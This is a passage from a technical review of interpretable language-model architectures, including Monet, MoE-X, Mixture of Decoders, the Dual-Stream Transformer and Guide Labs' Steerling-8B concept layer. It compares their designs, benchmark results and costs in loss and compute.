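Other researchers are less convinced that one label can describe an expert. *RouterInterp* proposes that each expert handles a collection of unrelated, narrow features. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) translated the output directions of 8,192 experts into words and inspected the top ten for each. Only about 15% of the experts had ten words from one clear category, and 12% had mostly common tokens and fragments. The high label scores don't rule out experts with several functions, because one function can still dominate an expert's 40 strongest passages.

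### Monet's 262,144 experts

One response is to use so many experts that each can have a single function. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from two sets of 512 parts.

In the simpler version, one set contains bottom halves, each with a first matrix and an activation function. The other set contains top halves, each with a second matrix. Any bottom half can feed any top half, which gives 512 × 512 possible experts. The router assigns weights within each set separately, then multiplies the weights of the two halves to get each expert's weight. If two bottom halves have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and two top halves have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the four active experts have weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. A second version joins left and right halves instead.

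Once the router has set the weights, the layer's output is an exact sum over these combinations. But the combinations are not independent experts, because each half belongs to 512 of them. The router cannot increase a bottom half's weight in one combination without also increasing it in the others.

Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. The table shows their average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

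| Parameters, dense / Monet | Dense | Monet, left and right halves | Monet, bottom and top halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The better version is 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points behind, despite having slightly more parameters. With five examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size is 1.7 points. Monet also loses the usual saving in computation, because it runs all the halves for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero. It does this to make the calculation efficient on GPUs.

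Park and colleagues judged interpretability partly from examples. One expert responds to the names of US states. Two others respond to "Bay", one in phrases such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian".

They also removed groups of experts and measured how the model's accuracy changed. They counted an expert as a specialist in a school or university subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly there as in any other subject. Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy on chemistry questions by 5.5 percentage points, and removing the biology experts lowered it on biology by 4.7, while most other subjects changed by less than 2. For law, the drop was only 0.8 points. The drops in chemistry and biology are substantial for a model that gets about 35% of the questions right when guessing would give 25%. By the same criterion, OLMoE had no subject specialists, which fits the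 finding by Herbst and colleagues that ordinary experts specialise in tasks.

The effect was clearer in a version trained on computer code. Removing its Python experts lowered its success rate on Python problems by 30.6 points and on problems in five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. When 4.1% of the experts in an ordinary Monet model were removed, the probability that it would continue a toxic prompt with toxic text fell from 93% to 77%, and average benchmark accuracy did not change. Removing 14.4% reduced the probability to 56% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

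The removal tests show that knowledge is separated enough for targeted deletion. They provide less evidence about individual experts, because each test removes thousands of them. *Research Log*, a forum post on independent experiments, reports that Monet also handles the first token of a text poorly. Many attention heads attend to this token when they don't need to attend elsewhere. Adding a small ordinary MLP helped, but it made the model somewhat less interpretable, because the MLP can do computation that the experts would otherwise do.

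### MoE-X and a test with known answers

Yang and colleagues took a different approach with MoE-X. It has only eight experts per layer, two of them active, and is designed to keep most neurons inside those experts inactive. The experts use ReLU activations. In the team's chess model, this reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

The router also favours experts that are likely to have few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number. If an expert's weights behave like random draws from normal distributions, the router can calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the inputs to that expert's neurons with little computation. When μ is −1 and σ is 1, for example, about 16% of the inputs are positive, so about 325 of 2,048 neurons are active. Favouring these experts reduces the number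 of active neurons but makes the selection harder to explain. The ratio μ/σ depends nonlinearly on the whole vector, so the router's score is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the stream.

Yang and colleagues trained models on written records of chess games and checked whether their neurons represented the position on the board, which is known. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each property of the board, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position. The models in the table use the same number of parameters per token. GELU is a common activation function in ordinary MLPs.

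| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all of MoE-X's gain in coverage came from using a mixture of experts. ReLU further raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, and the special router added only about 0.01. Without ReLU, the router slightly reduced coverage.

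Monet and SoLU, both designed for interpretability, did worse than the plain dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet suffers because its experts share their halves and so cannot work independently. They were testing a competitor's design in a small chess model, while Monet's own evidence comes from text, so the result doesn't invalidate the removal experiments, but it does show how much conclusions depend on the test. The losses also call for some caution, because MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model and so had a head start even though the number of training steps was equal.

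Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X beats GPT-2 on ordinary text, but the comparison is uneven because the small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token and stores several times as many, while GPT-2 Small has 124 million in total. An ordinary mixture of experts of the same size is a better baseline. On OpenWebText, the small MoE-X had a loss of 2.97 nats, compared with 2.91 for the ordinary mixture and 3.13 for GPT-2. The medium MoE-X had a loss of 2.69 nats, compared with 2.74 for the ordinary mixture. Sparse experts therefore did not consistently increase the loss in these two comparisons.

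In an automated interpretability test on 1,000 neurons, the small MoE-X did about as well as an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium one did better. Inserting that SAE into GPT-2 raised the model's loss by 0.33 nats. MoE-X needs no such insertion because the neurons tested are already part of the model.

### Mixture of Decoders

The number of experts also matters in image models. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that an expert in a small mixture might respond to alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts grew, disabling a single expert affected fewer image classes.

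James Oldfield, who led that work, and colleagues later developed Mixture of Decoders (2025), which converts a trained language model instead of training one from scratch. It replaces an MLP with tens of thousands of linear sub-layers, only a few of which are active for any token. The sub-layers all read the same hidden vector z, and a separate set of strengths a₁, a₂ and so on determines how much each contributes:

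output = a₁W₁z + a₂W₂z + …

To avoid storing tens of thousands of full matrices, the design makes every W a copy of one shared matrix D, with its rows rescaled by a short list of numbers c. The sum then simplifies to

output = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) ⊙ Dz

For example, if Dz is (2, 3), and one active sub-layer has strength 1 and scaling list (1, 0) while the other has strength 2 and scaling list (0, 1), their contributions are (2, 0) and (0, 6), which sum to (2, 6). The division among sub-layers is exact once the strengths and z are known, but computing the strengths and z involves nonlinear steps.

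The Mixture of Decoders layer learns to imitate the original MLP, so it leaves some error, as an SAE does. Oldfield and colleagues compared it with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce what an MLP does to its input. In language models with up to 3 billion parameters, it imitated the MLP more closely than transcoders did with the same number of active units. Its units were about as specialised as those of the older methods on probing and steering tests. The design therefore leaves some imitation error and requires extra training, but it doesn't require training a new model from scratch.

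### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

Expert routing divides the MLP but still adds all the outputs to one residual stream. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two. Attention writes to a token stream, which starts as the token embeddings, and the MLPs write to a context stream, which starts at zero. The model adds the two streams before computing queries, keys, MLP inputs and logits.

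An ordinary transformer's final vector also splits into attention outputs and MLP outputs, so that split alone does not improve attribution. Separating the channels restricts what attention can move, because a head's values come only from the token stream. If an MLP computes at the word "Paris" that the country is France, no later head can copy that result to the end of the sentence, although the result can still affect where later heads attend.

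A stricter version freezes the token stream at the original embeddings. Each head then moves a fixed vector for each token, multiplied by an attention weight, and cannot pass on the output of an earlier head. With six layers of six heads, this leaves 37 routes to the logits, one through each of the 36 heads and one that skips attention, compared with 7⁶ = 117,649 in the path expansion of an attention-only model of the same shape. The MLPs and attention weights remain nonlinear.

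Kerce and Fox also limit mixing between heads. They divide each 516-entry vector into six blocks, one per head. An ordinary dense matrix has 266,256 weights and lets every entry of one block affect every entry of another. Scalar mixing instead uses a table of 36 numbers, which a person can read directly, to set how strongly each block adds to each of the others. The order of entries within a block stays the same. With full separation, no block affects another at this step. All versions use ordinary dense matrices for queries and keys.

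| Mixing between heads | Loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dense in attention and MLPs | 2.42 | – |
| Scalar in attention, dense in MLPs | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Separate in attention, dense in MLPs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Separate in attention and MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Some of the increase may come from having fewer weights. A fully separated matrix with six blocks has a sixth as many weights as a dense one, and Kerce and Fox don't describe compensating for this.

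The model in the first row already has two streams, so the table doesn't show how much separating them raises the loss. A different experiment, with a larger vocabulary and less training, measured this using scalar mixing throughout. The loss was 2.58 nats with one stream, 2.67 with two, and 2.66 with the token stream frozen, so separation raised it by 3 to 3.5%. Freezing the token stream makes attention much easier to trace, and it did not raise the loss further. If the increase from separation adds to the 2.5% that Kerce and Fox emphasise, their recommended design is about 6% worse than an ordinary transformer, though they did not test that combination directly.

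Kerce and Fox removed one stream at a time from a trained model to test whether the streams serve different functions. Removing the context stream raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.12 nats (9.5%), while removing the token stream raised it to 3.89 (36%). They conclude that the token stream carries the essential content and the context stream refines it.

The results fit that description, but they don't show that the two streams carry fully separate information. The model without a token stream still did far better than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of more than 8 nats with a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens. The MLPs read both streams, so they can copy information about the tokens into the context stream. Removing a stream also gives the rest of the model inputs unlike any in its training.

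Another test replaced the token stream with the embeddings of random tokens. This raised the loss by 28%, less than setting the stream to zero did. Kerce and Fox describe the random embeddings as more damaging and argue from this that the model relies on learned structure in the stream, but their figures don't support that argument.

Kerce and Fox also made attention more selective by multiplying its scores by 16 before softmax, so that each head attended almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% with scalar mixing, 27% with separate heads and 20% with dense mixing. They take these limited increases as evidence that the models learned discrete steps, such as selecting a particular earlier word. The restrictions on mixing probably don't explain why the increases were limited, since the loss rose by a similar amount with dense mixing.

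All of these models are small, with 23 million parameters according to one part of the paper and 29 million according to others. Kerce and Fox trained them on a single graphics card, using only a collection of school materials on mathematics, science and reading, much of it with explicit reasoning steps. They acknowledge that such orderly text probably makes interpretable structure easier to learn, and that the loss in capability could be greater for larger models trained on web text.

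## An additive concept layer before the output: Steerling-8B

In models with sparse bottlenecks or expert routing, features and experts acquire their roles during training, and researchers have to label them afterwards. A developer can instead choose a list of concepts first and train a model to express its predictions in terms of them. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, which *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. Most of the model is an ordinary transformer, with a layer of concepts added between the transformer and the output.

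### Two forerunners

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, classify things in two steps. A network for identifying birds might first estimate whether the bird in a picture has a red breast or a hooked beak, then compute a score for each species as a weighted sum of those estimates. Each term in the sum is the exact contribution of a named concept to the score. But someone has to label the concepts in the training examples, and the second step can use only those concepts. In 2024 Aya Ismail, a founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues extended the idea to generative models and added unlabeled concepts, which could represent whatever the named ones left out.

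Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, use word senses instead of named concepts. Each word has several fixed sense vectors (16 in the main model), which can capture different aspects of its meaning. A transformer assigns a non-negative weight to every sense of every word in the text. The model then adds the weighted vectors and multiplies the sum by the output matrix. Each logit is therefore an exact sum over word senses, with 1,600 terms for a text of 100 words. A Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a 124-million-parameter transformer, an increase of 37%. The sum doesn't explain the weights, which come from an ordinary transformer, and Steerling-8B has a similar gap.

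### Splitting the final vector

At each position in the text, Steerling-8B's transformer produces a final vector h with 4,096 entries. Two small networks read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. One network covers 33,732 known concepts, which have names. The other covers 101,196 unknown concepts, whose meanings emerge during training. Each concept also has a learned vector. Multiplying the vectors by their activations and adding them up gives a known part k and an unknown part n. Whatever is left of h is the residual r, so

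h = k + n + r

If u is a token's column of the unembedding matrix, the token's logit is

logit = u·k + u·n + u·r

Suppose h is (3, 2), and u for the token "butter" is (1, 0.5), which gives a logit of 4.0. Two known concepts are active:

- "cooking" has an activation of 0.9 and the vector (2, 0), so it contributes (1.8, 0).
- "France" has an activation of 0.5 and the vector (0, 2), so it contributes (0, 1).

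One unknown concept contributes (0.8, 0.4), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.6). Multiplying each part by u gives 1.8 for cooking, 0.5 for France, 1.0 for the unknown concept and 0.7 for the residual, and these add up to 4.0.

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position, so each logit is the sum of up to 160 concept terms and the residual. Madsen and colleagues' equations include no normalisation between the concept layer and the unembedding, so this sum avoids the error that LayerNorm causes in direct logit attribution.

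Removing "cooking" lowers the logit by exactly 1.8, provided the residual keeps its old value. Recalculating the residual would add the removed vector to it, so the logit would stay at 4.0.

The three parts always add back up to h, so splitting it doesn't change the model's output. An SAE attached to the last layer of an ordinary model gives the same kind of sum if one keeps its error term. Steerling-8B differs in how Guide Labs trained it, and how useful the sum is depends on whether that training made the named concepts accurate and the residual small.

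### A library of 33,732 concepts

The training text runs to more than a trillion tokens, far too much for people to label, so Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas. It worked in four stages:

1. A program split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, or chunks. A 24-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral tagged each chunk with phrases describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags.
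2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, and a filter discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups.
3. The Mistral model named the remaining groups. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and further labels for tone, demographic references and alignment brought the total to 33,732.
4. A smaller model learned from 2.3 million of these chunks and then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

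About 38% of the concepts concern science, 15% technology, 15% the social sciences and 8% medicine. They range from broad themes to narrow topics such as a particular machine learning technique.

To test whether people recognise the concepts, the researchers listed the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. Nine people who hadn't seen the concepts' names judged 55% of the lists they rated to form a recognisable concept, and 17% to be incoherent or noisy. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but incorrect concepts 2.72 or less.

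These ratings support the names, but they don't show that the labels on individual chunks are correct. A language model used the same scale to rate how relevant the labels were to their chunks. Labels derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, while those from the smaller model, which Steerling-8B mostly learned from, averaged 2.94. The ratings also don't test what Steerling-8B does with a concept, because the people in the study saw words from the training text instead.

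### Four losses and a guard against leakage

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order.

The concept loss teaches the known concepts to match their labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. If a concept's activations at three masked tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the estimated probability that it occurs at least once is

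1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.78

and training moves this number towards 1 if the label is present and towards 0 if not.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. If the unknown concepts did this perfectly and the known concepts matched their labels, the residual would be zero. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, to discourage the unknown part from repeating the known one. Training also randomly drops some of the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

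None of these losses alone prevents concept leakage, in which a concept carries information beyond what its name describes. The language-modelling loss encourages leakage, because slight variations in a concept's activation can help predict the next word. To limit leakage, the program at first replaced the predicted activations with the true labels before calculating the output. Each label is either 0 or 1, so its strength can't carry extra information. The proportion of replacements fell to half during the main training run and to zero during a final stage of 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when people use the model.

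Madsen and colleagues tested the guard on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by asking a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes match the concept's name. This alignment score rose to about 3.7 when labels replaced half of the predictions, but stayed near 2.6 when the replacements stopped early in training.

Steerling-8B scored 3.73 before the final stage and 3.77 after it, so the concepts' vectors still matched their names about as well after the guard was removed. But the score doesn't measure when or how strongly a concept is active, and leaked information could be in those activations. The Mistral model that gave the scores had also named the concepts.

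### How much the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure concept contribution by comparing the sizes of the three parts of a logit, ignoring their signs:

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the "butter" example, this is 3.3/4.0, or 0.825. Steerling-8B averaged 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after the final stage, and 0.893 after Guide Labs trained it to follow instructions.

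A high concept contribution doesn't always mean that the concepts decide the answer. If the known part is 10, the unknown part −9 and the residual 1, the contribution is 0.95, even though the residual supplies half the total of 2. The choice between tokens also depends on differences between their logits. Suppose "butter" gets 3.3 from the concepts and 0.7 from the residual, while "jam" gets 3.4 and 0.1. The concepts supply more than 80% of each logit, but the model chooses "butter" only because of the residual.

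The 0.876 also combines named and unnamed concepts. Neither the text of the paper nor the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives separate figures for the two, so readers can't tell how much of the score comes from named concepts. Named concepts are the main thing this design offers that an SAE does not. Guide Labs has to find names for the unnamed ones after training, as with SAE features.

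One experiment suggests that the unknown concepts are important. To save memory, Steerling-8B compresses their 101,196 vectors by confining them to 256 dimensions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this compression lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80. Loss did not measurably change, so the residual apparently represented what the unknown concepts no longer could.

Each concept has its own vector, which Madsen and colleagues say lets the design sidestep superposition. But the 33,732 known vectors still have to overlap because they share only 4,096 dimensions, and so do the unknown vectors in their 256 dimensions. Many combinations of activations could therefore rebuild the same h, and a concept's share depends on which combination the two small networks produce.

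The evidence about the residual is mixed. The design Guide Labs first described had no residual. In December 2025, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo) reported that models whose output could come only from concepts performed almost as well as ordinary ones. But in later tests on 1.5-billion-parameter models, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% without a residual, compared with 36% with one, and the loss stayed well above that of the model with a residual. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual.

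Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B did much less harm. Guide Labs reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. The residual may matter most while the model is learning, or multiple-choice benchmarks may miss part of the damage, since a model can predict text less accurately and still rank the right answer first.

### The scaling study

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. They fitted two kinds of curve to the losses. One assumes that the lowest loss achievable with compute C is proportional to C^(−b), so a larger b means that loss falls faster as compute increases. The other includes a minimum loss that would remain even with unlimited compute and data. The ranges are 90% intervals.

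| Family | b | Range of b | Floor (nats) | Range of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.058–0.062 | 1.86 | 1.52–1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 0.067–0.072 | 1.19 | 0.49–1.59 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.049–0.057 | 2.66 | 1.95–2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 0.069–0.075 | 1.94 | 0.14–2.47 |

The best number of parameters also grew somewhat faster with compute budget in models with concepts. The exponent rose from 0.528 to 0.621 in next-token models and from 0.632 to 0.686 in diffusion models.

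Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that its performance penalty does not grow with scale. But a fixed difference in exponents means that the relative difference in loss changes with scale. Taken literally, these exponents mean that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss of the concept models, relative to ordinary ones, by about 2% in the next-token family and 4% in the diffusion family, so the concept models would eventually become better than ordinary ones.

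The fitted floors point the same way, but the concept-layer model's floor is 0.7 nats below the ordinary model's, which is hard to believe. An ordinary transformer could compute the same h, and therefore make the same predictions, and the concept layer adds no information that would lower the floor.

The likely cause, as Madsen and colleagues recognise, is the fixed size of the library. In the smallest models, most of the parameters belong to the concept layer, which raises their loss and makes the later improvement look steeper. By the paper's formula, the layer also uses about two thirds of the training compute in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, but only 3% in Steerling-8B. It is harder to tell how much less the model learns from each token, because the curves are distorted.

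The range of compute is also narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. Each family has only four compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models (a factor of 17) and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for concept models (a factor of 31). The range exceeds a factor of a thousand only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no ordinary counterpart.

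Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The curve with a floor gave 2.61 nats and a curve without one gave 2.25, while the actual loss was 2.72. The first prediction is fairly good for a model that used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the fit. But this comparison tests whether concept models follow their own curve, not how far that curve lies from the one for ordinary models. The error of 0.11 nats is also larger than many of the penalties found for other designs, such as the penalty of about 0.05 nats from converting TinyLlama to bilinear layers.

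The researchers made similar predictions for the interpretability measures, one set using only total compute and the other using the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment with names, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
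| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than predicted from compute alone, and Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents it as better than predicted. But the loss was two and a half times as high as the other prediction, which came from a curve that fitted the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation in this measure instead of 75%. Instruction training then raised the loss to 2.86, so the known and unknown parts overlapped more in the version meant for conversation.

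The concept loss is a weak measure because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all absent from any given chunk. In tests of the labelling model, chunks had about eight concepts each. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. The announcement's figure of 96.2% AUC is better evidence that the model detects concepts. It means that a concept's activation is usually higher for a passage that contains the concept than for one that doesn't.

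Among the small models, all four measures improved with compute. Guide Labs found that larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the known and unknown parts separate, while more training text brought each concept's vector closer to the concept's name. This is encouraging, because a design could easily have become less interpretable as the network grew. But the measures cover only the concept layer, so they don't show that large networks become easier to understand as a whole.

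The falling share of parameters also depends on keeping the library the same size. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two sets of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one for its vector, so a million known concepts would add about 8.2 billion parameters and roughly double the size of Steerling-8B. Compressing them the way the unknown concepts are compressed could reduce the number of added parameters, but it might also reduce how much the concepts explain.

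### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and compared it with six models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average scores, in percent, on seven benchmarks before instruction training and on six after it.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
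| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the other models average 57.8 and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues give. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek with less compute, which is a respectable result. After instruction training, the others average 45.4 and Steerling-8B scores 26% lower, although the paper describes it as competitive. All six models date from 2023 to early 2025.

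The other models' scores mostly come from their developers' reports, and the test conditions may have differed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo 2 scores 79.8%, while the other base models all score between 46 and 53%.

More importantly, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer. The models were trained on different data, and LLaDA is the only other diffusion model. Steerling-8B's main training run also had problems unrelated to concepts. It masked too many tokens in its later stages, and the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text contained little mathematics or code. The final stage corrected much of this, raising MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4%, but the model still solved only 8.5% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test that the comparison leaves out.

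A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text with the same schedule. The closest evidence comes from Ismail and colleagues, who trained models of three sizes in each family with and without concepts. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same throughout training, and they describe the remaining gap as a "fixed tax". But Madsen and colleagues point out that, at around 1 billion parameters, accuracy on standard benchmarks is too close to guessing to distinguish one design from another. Ismail and colleagues also used the same transformer in both versions without equalizing compute, so the models with concepts used additional compute for the concept layer.

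### What the concepts leave unexplained

The exact sum covers only the last step. It shows how much the concept "France" raised the logit for "butter", but not why the 32 layers below activated "France". Those layers have ordinary attention and MLPs, with all the nonlinear steps that other designs try to remove or constrain. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. By contrast, the ParityTransformer's bottlenecks restrict what each layer's MLP can use.

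The network may already have computed its answer by the last layer. If that answer is "Paris", the concept layer can represent it with "France" and "capital cities" whether or not either concept helped produce it. The concepts would then correctly describe the answer's subject rather than the computation behind it.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* compares the concept layer to an SAE and warns that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The warning is too strong for the final step, where each active concept changes the logits by a known amount. It is a fair concern about the earlier computation, and the concept loss rewards the model for producing the expected labels.

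Steering experiments provide some evidence about how the rest of the network responds to concepts. To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the residual stream in several layers, so that later layers can react to it. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strong the steering was. The network had not been trained with such interventions, and having exact shares at the output did not make it respond to them.

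Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. In short phases, it added a concept's vector and rewarded the model for activating the concept and using related words. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The expression score rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality score from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality, so steering expressed the concept more clearly but made the text considerably less fluent.

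Results from ordinary models suggest further caution about this kind of steering. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated one. Both effects could occur in Steerling-8B when one adds a concept's vector in an earlier layer, because the following layers are nonlinear. Neither can occur in the final sum before softmax, which is linear by design.

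Steerling-8B has had little outside testing. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested it by replacing its predicted concept activations with chosen values, and also tested an ordinary Qwen model. According to the paper's subtitle, mechanistic methods in general "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". The study describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but most are not, so it is a weak basis for judging the whole concept library.

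Guide Labs also advertises that Steerling-8B can trace its output to the prompt and to the training data. Neither method is as exact as the concept sum. For the prompt, it uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the reference point. This is a better reference than an arbitrary vector because the model learned during training what a missing token looks like. But the method passes through vectors partway between the mask and the real token, which did not appear in training. It also samples the gradient at a limited number of points, so the resulting shares are approximate.

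To find related training data, the program searches an index of about 11 billion chunks for those most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues say that similarity doesn't show that a chunk influenced the model, and that such a search is meaningful if it reflects the model's own representations. This is guaranteed when the same network produces both the prediction and the index. Steerling-8B's index instead comes from the separate model that labelled the corpus, and a third, small network translates Steerling-8B's vectors into that model's format. The search can find passages on the same subject, but its results depend on all three networks.

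## What the designs cost on a common scale

Guide Labs has not published an otherwise identical model without Steerling-8B's concept layer, so it is uncertain how much the layer reduces capability. Most of the other designs have closer baselines, but researchers report results in different units, such as nats, benchmark points and training tokens. The table compares the designs, and its third column lists what must be taken from a particular run for the sum to be exact.

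| Design | What is exact | Held fixed | Number of terms | Largest model tested (parameters) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without LayerNorm | Logit as a sum of component outputs | Attention weights, neuron activations | One per head and MLP | 1.5 billion | 0 to 0.07 nats |
| Attention-only | Logit as a sum of paths through heads | Attention weights, normalisation scales | (1 + heads)^layers | 182 million | 0.263 nats at equal compute; 0.006 at equal parameters, with twice the compute |
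| Bilinear MLPs | Each MLP's output as a sum over eigenvectors | Normalisation scale | One per dimension in a single layer; degree doubles with each further layer | 1.1 billion | 6% more training data |
| Bilinear MLPs and attention | Whole model as a polynomial, apart from normalisation | Normalisation scales | Degree up to 10^layers | 500 million | About 4% more data |
| Sparse weights | Each neuron's input as a short sum | Attention weights, activations and scales, to reach the logits | A few per neuron | Tens of millions, counting only nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
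| Parity bottleneck | Each MLP's input as a sum of features | Choice of features, rescaling | 48 per MLP | 1.3 billion | 8 to 14 times the compute |
| Monet's experts | Each expert layer's output as a sum over experts | Router's weights | One per active expert | 4.1 billion | 0.6 to 1.0 points of accuracy |
| Two streams, token stream frozen | What attention moves, as a sum over heads and source tokens | Attention weights, scales | 1 + heads × layers routes | 29 million | 2.5 to 7.9% higher loss, plus about 3% for the second stream |
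| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | Logit as a sum of concepts and a residual | Concept activations, residual | Up to 160 concepts at any depth | 8 billion | Benchmark scores 11% below models with 2 to 16 times the compute |

Monet is the only mixture of experts in the table. Ordinary mixtures give the same kind of sum and save compute.

The fourth column counts the terms in a fully expanded sum, although tensor similarity can compare two bilinear models without expanding it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who devised tensor similarity, describe bilinear models as competitive with standard ones, but they cite earlier studies for this and do not measure it themselves.

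### Converting loss into compute

Madsen and colleagues found that the loss of their ordinary next-token models fell in proportion to C^(−0.06), where C is training compute. Under this rule, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 4%, so even a small gap in loss is worth a lot of compute. If a design's loss is r times that of a standard model with equal compute, and falls at the same rate, then

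compute multiplier = r^(1/0.06) = r^16.7

| Comparison | r | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear MLPs, equal data | 1.337/1.321 = 1.012 | 1.2 |
| GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm | 3.080/3.013 = 1.022 | 1.4 |
| Two streams, scalar mixing between heads | 1.025 | 1.5 |
| The same, adding the cost of the second stream | about 1.06 | 2.6 |
| Two streams, fully separate heads | 1.079 | 3.6 |
| Attention-only, equal compute | 2.069/1.806 = 1.146 | about 10 |

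The rule also converts a compute factor into an increase in loss. At equal compute, the ParityTransformer's factor of 8 to 14 corresponds to a loss 13 to 17% higher, and the weight-sparse models' factor of 100 to 1,000 corresponds to a loss 32 to 51% higher.

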